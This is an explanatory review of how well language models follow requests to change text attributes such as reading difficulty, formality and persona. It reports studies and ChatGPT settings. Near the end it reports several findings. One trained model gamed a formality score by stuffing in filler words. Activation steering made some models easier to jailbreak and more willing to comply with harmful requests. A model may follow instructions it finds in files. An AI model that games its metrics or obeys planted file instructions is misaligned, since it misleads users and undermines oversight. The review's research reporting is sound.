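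Each text and each request is a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. Suppose a text scores 0.3 for both reading difficulty and formality. A user wants the difficulty raised to 0.8, roughly from grade 6 to grade 11, with no change in formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.7 and a formality of 0.6.

- The steering error is the straight-line distance between the request and the output, √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32.
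- The undershoot is the missing 0.1 of difficulty divided by the requested change of 0.5, or 0.2. Overshooting by 0.1 would give the same figure.
- The side effect is the unwanted 0.3 of formality divided by the total distance the text moved, √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, which gives 0.6.

The side-effect score equals the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one. It is 0 if the text moves exactly in the requested direction and 1 if it moves perpendicular to that direction.

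When a request covers several attributes, this score also counts changes made in the wrong proportions. If a user asks for equal increases in difficulty and formality and gets only the increase in difficulty, the angle is 45 degrees and the score is 0.71, although no other attribute has changed. So a high score doesn't always mean the model changed something the user wanted left alone.

### Requests along and against the usual correlation

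The main test had 2,048 requests, each to change three of the four attributes of a news article, Reddit post, television recap or passage from a novel. The prompts described the size of each change with words such as "slightly" and "much". Chang and colleagues grouped the scores into equally broad steps so that the vague wording would not count against the model.

Llama 3.3 70B, the largest Llama model in the test, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the attribute levels at random. A model would have this error if it missed each of the four attributes by about 0.23, which for reading difficulty is more than two school grades. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did only slightly better, at 0.429.

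Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. The median over- or undershoot fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly improved. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median side-effect score of any model, but it was still 0.718, which means its typical rewrite moved about 46 degrees away from the requested direction.

Texts that are harder to read are usually also more formal. Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.404 on requests that followed this correlation, such as "harder to read and more formal", and 0.535 on requests that went against it, such as "harder to read but less formal". The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the test showed the same pattern. Even when a request mentioned only difficulty, the Llama model tended to raise formality as well.

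Such requests are unusual but not contradictory. By these formulas, a rambling story told in very long sentences full of pronouns and verbs is both hard to read and informal. Hu and Li created a similar difficulty with their skewed Yelp reviews, where a request for one attribute also produced another that usually accompanied it. Here, however, the correlation may not come only from the training texts. After allowing for the source text and the request, Chang and colleagues found that many correlations between attributes in Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites had the opposite sign from those in the source texts. They regard this analysis as preliminary, but it suggests that the model added some correlations of its own.

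More detailed prompts didn't solve the problem. With Llama 3.1 8B, the best wording reduced the median over- or undershoot from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe under every wording, including one that told the model to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward.

The formulas only partly capture what a reader would notice. When Chang and colleagues asked a language model which of two texts was more formal, its answer matched the formula's 73 per cent of the time. For variety of vocabulary, the answers matched 67 per cent of the time. Steering error might therefore overstate or understate how far a rewrite falls short of what a user wanted.

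### Outputs that are possible but rare

A model may fail a request because it can't write a suitable text or because it seldom does. To distinguish the two, Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write up to 128 versions for each request and kept the one with the lowest steering error. The best of four versions had a median error of 0.404, lower than that of GPT-4.1's single attempt. The small model could therefore write better texts than it usually did.

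If one version in 100 meets a request, 128 attempts include at least one success 72 per cent of the time. But the search takes a lot of computation, and each doubling of the number of versions lowered the median error by at most 0.031. It also requires a program that can score every version, which is easy to write for reading difficulty but much harder for an attribute such as tact.

Reinforcement learning can make the rare outputs more common. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the steering error as a penalty, on a simpler task that involved only reading difficulty and formality. Each training request changed one of the two. The table gives average scores on new texts, including those for two models trained with only part of the penalty.

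| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Over- or undershoot | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained only on over- or undershoot | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained only on side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

The trained model beat the best of 128 attempts by the original model, so the original would probably have needed more than 128 attempts to match it on many requests. Almost all of the gain came from delivering the right amount of change. Side effects rose slightly, partly because the original had returned 13 per cent of the texts unchanged, which gave those texts no side effects but an undershoot of 1.

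Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests that named both attributes. The gap in side effects between requests that went against the usual correlation and requests that followed it shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, mostly because side effects got worse for the requests that followed it. The side-effect score for those requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while the score for requests against the correlation fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

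One rewrite shows how a model can satisfy a scoring formula while making the text harder to read. When asked to make a news story less formal, the trained model added so many filler words that the share of adverbs rose from 4 to 14 per cent and that of interjections from almost 0 to 7 per cent. The filler lowered the formality score as requested, but it also lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the reading level from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6.

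### What users can reach by rewording

Ordinary users can't score 128 drafts with a program. They read one answer, reword the request and try again. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, measured how far this gets them. Their framework divides a user's disappointment into two parts:

best possible − achieved = (best possible − best producible) + (best producible − achieved).

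The first part is the producibility gap, the difference between the user's ideal output and the best output the model can write. The second is the steerability gap, the difference between that best output and the one the user gets. Suppose a user would give the ideal headline 10 points, the best headline the model could write 9, and the headline they got 6. The producibility gap is then 1 point and the steerability gap is 3.

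To isolate the second gap, Vafa and colleagues had a model rewrite a news headline in a particular style, then asked people to get the same model to reproduce this target headline. The model had already written the target, so the producibility gap was zero. Participants saw both headlines and had five attempts, but could not use words that appeared only in the target. Separate raters were very satisfied with only 17 per cent of the results. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only about half the time, as if participants had been rewording their prompts at random.

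The ban on words from the target made the task harder than everyday use. The five language models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. A larger study of ten image generators, which had no such ban, had similar results. Raters found 60 per cent of the images unsatisfactory. They also judged that 54 per cent of participants' first prompts described the target better than the resulting images did. In those cases, the model failed to follow a reasonably good description.

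Users' own revisions accounted for only part of the improvement they achieved. Vafa and colleagues had a language model reword each first prompt without seeing the target, and the best of these attempts achieved 52 per cent of the participants' improvement. When users instead chose between suggested variations of an image, and the program had learned how different to make the suggestions, the average improvement was more than twice as large as when they rewrote the prompt.

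A model can have a small steerability gap without being useful. A model that can produce only one output has a steerability gap of zero, because users always get the best output it can produce. When Vafa and colleagues restricted an image generator to fewer outputs, users came closer to their targets, but the model could produce fewer of the images that people might want.

### Asking an assistant for a number

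SteerLM's users request attribute values as numbers, and users can make the same kind of request to an assistant that was not trained on attribute labels. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked three small models for stories with a given formality between 0 and 1. After each story, a program gave the model the requested and measured values, along with feedback that the story was too formal or too informal. The model then tried again, writing up to five stories in all.

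Cheng and colleagues distinguish between reaching a value and matching a request. They count a value as controllable if some request leads to it, within 0.1, from at least 90 per cent of conversation openings. A model that wrote a story with formality 0.9 when asked for 0.1, and 0.1 when asked for 0.9, could therefore count as fully controllable, even though its users would nearly always get a story with the wrong formality.

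Without examples, none of the three models could reach the whole scale in five attempts. With five example stories in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, and Qwen3-4B's typical miss was only 0.09. The feedback often made models overshoot, so they might follow a story that was too informal with one that was too formal.

Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones covered more of the formality scale, but accuracy improved little beyond 4 billion. Without examples, the 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Cheng and colleagues compare this with 0.33 for stories of random formality. A stricter comparison is a model that always writes at 0.5, which would also miss by 0.25 on average. The formality of the Qwen model's stories did rise with the requested value, but that value was a poor guide to how formal a story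 would be.

Results varied greatly between tasks. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly accurate when asked for a string of 1 to 10 characters, but poorly calibrated on formality. A string has an exact length, but a formality of 0.7 is undefined unless the prompt includes examples. Similarly, a verbosity of 4 had a different meaning for models trained on HelpSteer than for those trained on HelpSteer2.

### Requests against an assistant's defaults

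Most of these models are well behind the best of late 2026. A more recent paper, *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), compares plain prompts with activation steering, in which a developer adds a pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity as it writes. The table shows how well prompts alone worked for pairs of opposite requests, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over nine models.

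| Request | Score | Opposite request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 99.8 | Toxic | 15.4 |
| Formal | 99.2 | Informal | 41.5 |
| Serious | 98.2 | Humorous | 83.9 |
| Unbiased | 96.4 | Biased | 57.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 95.0 | No reasoning | 76.3 |
| Truthful | 76.9 | Deceptive | 73.0 |

The requests on the left mostly describe what an assistant does anyway, so a score near 100 doesn't show that the request had any effect. Those on the right are a better test. Toxicity has the lowest score, probably in large part because developers train assistants not to write toxic text. SteerLM also responded weakly to requests for toxicity. One form of activation steering raised the assistants' toxicity score to 61.0, so the models could produce toxic text but generally didn't when a user asked. Refusals are less likely to explain the informality score, since few developers would object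 to a casual tone. The same form of steering lowered that score to 15.4.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested requests at several levels of detail and found that control weakened steadily as the requests became more specific. For example, a model might manage to sound cheerful but not to express cheerfulness in a particular way. The tests changed one concept at a time, so they do not cover the conflicts between attributes that Chang and colleagues measured.

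A user can ask an assistant to write as a persona with an unusual combination of traits, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Surveys find fewer liberals who support it than liberals who oppose it. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) found that models were 9.7 per cent less steerable towards such personas than towards typical ones, with the largest effect for political views. The paper suggests that models overgeneralise from the demographic description and give the liberal a typical liberal's opinions. Fine-tuning on human feedback also narrowed the range of views that models expressed for a persona.

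In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), larger models responded better to prompts describing a persona, moving further across a map of political positions, but they still moved further in some directions than others. Detailed descriptions helped only sufficiently large models. The paper suggests that the uneven movement could arise because some ideological combinations are rare in the training data or because safety training altered them, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

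Requests for a personality trait also work unevenly. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the "Big Five" personality traits and found that asking for one generally increased it in dialogue. The effect was clear for openness and neuroticism but weaker for conscientiousness and agreeableness. Assistants may already be so agreeable that a request can add little, but they also tend to be open by default, and requests still increased their openness.

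Whether a request appears to work can depend on how researchers measure the trait. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness scores on a questionnaire. If the trait worked as it does in people, the models should also have become more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy hardly changed, and the small difference could easily have been chance. A test that used only the questionnaire would have shown a small steering error and missed this result.

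### Side effects on safety

Some side effects are harder for a user to notice than a change in formality. Most of the evidence on safety comes from activation steering, which shows how attributes are linked inside a model but gives only indirect evidence of what happens when a user asks for them in words. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models towards each of 67 behaviours and measured the effect on the others. Side effects were common and often one-way, so increasing behaviour A might change B even though increasing B did not change A. They were also largely predictable from the unsteered model, so a developer could check for them in advance.

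Steering a model on one attribute can change another that seems unrelated. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that steering against hallucination, the invention of facts, shifted models' political views in ways that differed between models. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that steering a model towards shorter answers made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. The answers stayed short after the researchers removed most of the harmful part of the steering, so the two effects can be separated, at least with this method.

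Routine checks can miss the side effects of steering. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. The steered models kept most of their general abilities and still refused most requests that were openly harmful, but they were much easier to manipulate with prompts written to get around refusals. They were easier to manipulate even when the steering method was designed to preserve refusals.

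Side effects can also make a model more cautious. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examined a method used during fine-tuning to keep a model from picking up an unwanted trait. When the trait was hallucination, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell by 39 to 85 percentage points across three models. Hallucination itself fell by much less, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

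### Settings in ChatGPT

OpenAI offers both ready-made settings and free-form instructions. Its help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists four adjustable characteristics, which appeared in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can also choose an overall personality. Developers have a separate setting for response length, which the company announced in *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*.

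| Setting | Who can set it | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, emojis | ChatGPT users | More, Default, Less |
| Personality | ChatGPT users | Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Cynical |
| Verbosity | Developers | Low, medium, high |

"More" and "Less" give a direction but no target, as do the "increase" and "decrease" labels in Padmakumar and colleagues' editing experiment. A researcher can check whether a response became warmer, but can't calculate a steering error because the user didn't request a specific level of warmth.

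In its description of the settings, OpenAI tries to rule out some side effects. Reducing warmth, for example, should not change a response's length or completeness. The help page illustrates this with two sets of job interview tips. The warmer one begins "You've got this", and the cooler one begins "Preparation should include company research". They are about the same length, but the cooler one is noticeably more formal and gives partly different advice. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but formality is the kind of attribute that could change along with warmth.

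OpenAI states that a personality affects only how ChatGPT communicates, not what it can do or which safety rules it follows. A personality also has limited influence on emails, code and other content that a user asks ChatGPT to create, which should follow the user's instructions and the context. A saved memory that the user prefers serious answers can override a Quirky personality. In its guide to GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns developers that safeguards may block or refuse some requests.

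A setting can also conflict with other text the model reads. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions than its earlier models, which gives developers more control. In the same guidance, OpenAI warns that the model can be more sensitive to instructions in files it has access to, and recommends checking those files. A developer who requests a brief, neutral style might therefore get a different one because of a forgotten instruction in a project file.

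OpenAI's help pages show sample responses for the ChatGPT settings but give no figures for how reliably the settings work. A journalist who tried them for a weekend wrote in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* that changes took effect instantly and that the settings did what their names suggest. This informal trial didn't measure side effects.

The verbosity setting may be less dependable. In *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that "low" had no effect on GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. According to the thread, the model receives low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and a fixed instruction to be concise. If this unconfirmed account is right, "high" is only a middling length on that scale, and the fixed instruction conflicts with it.
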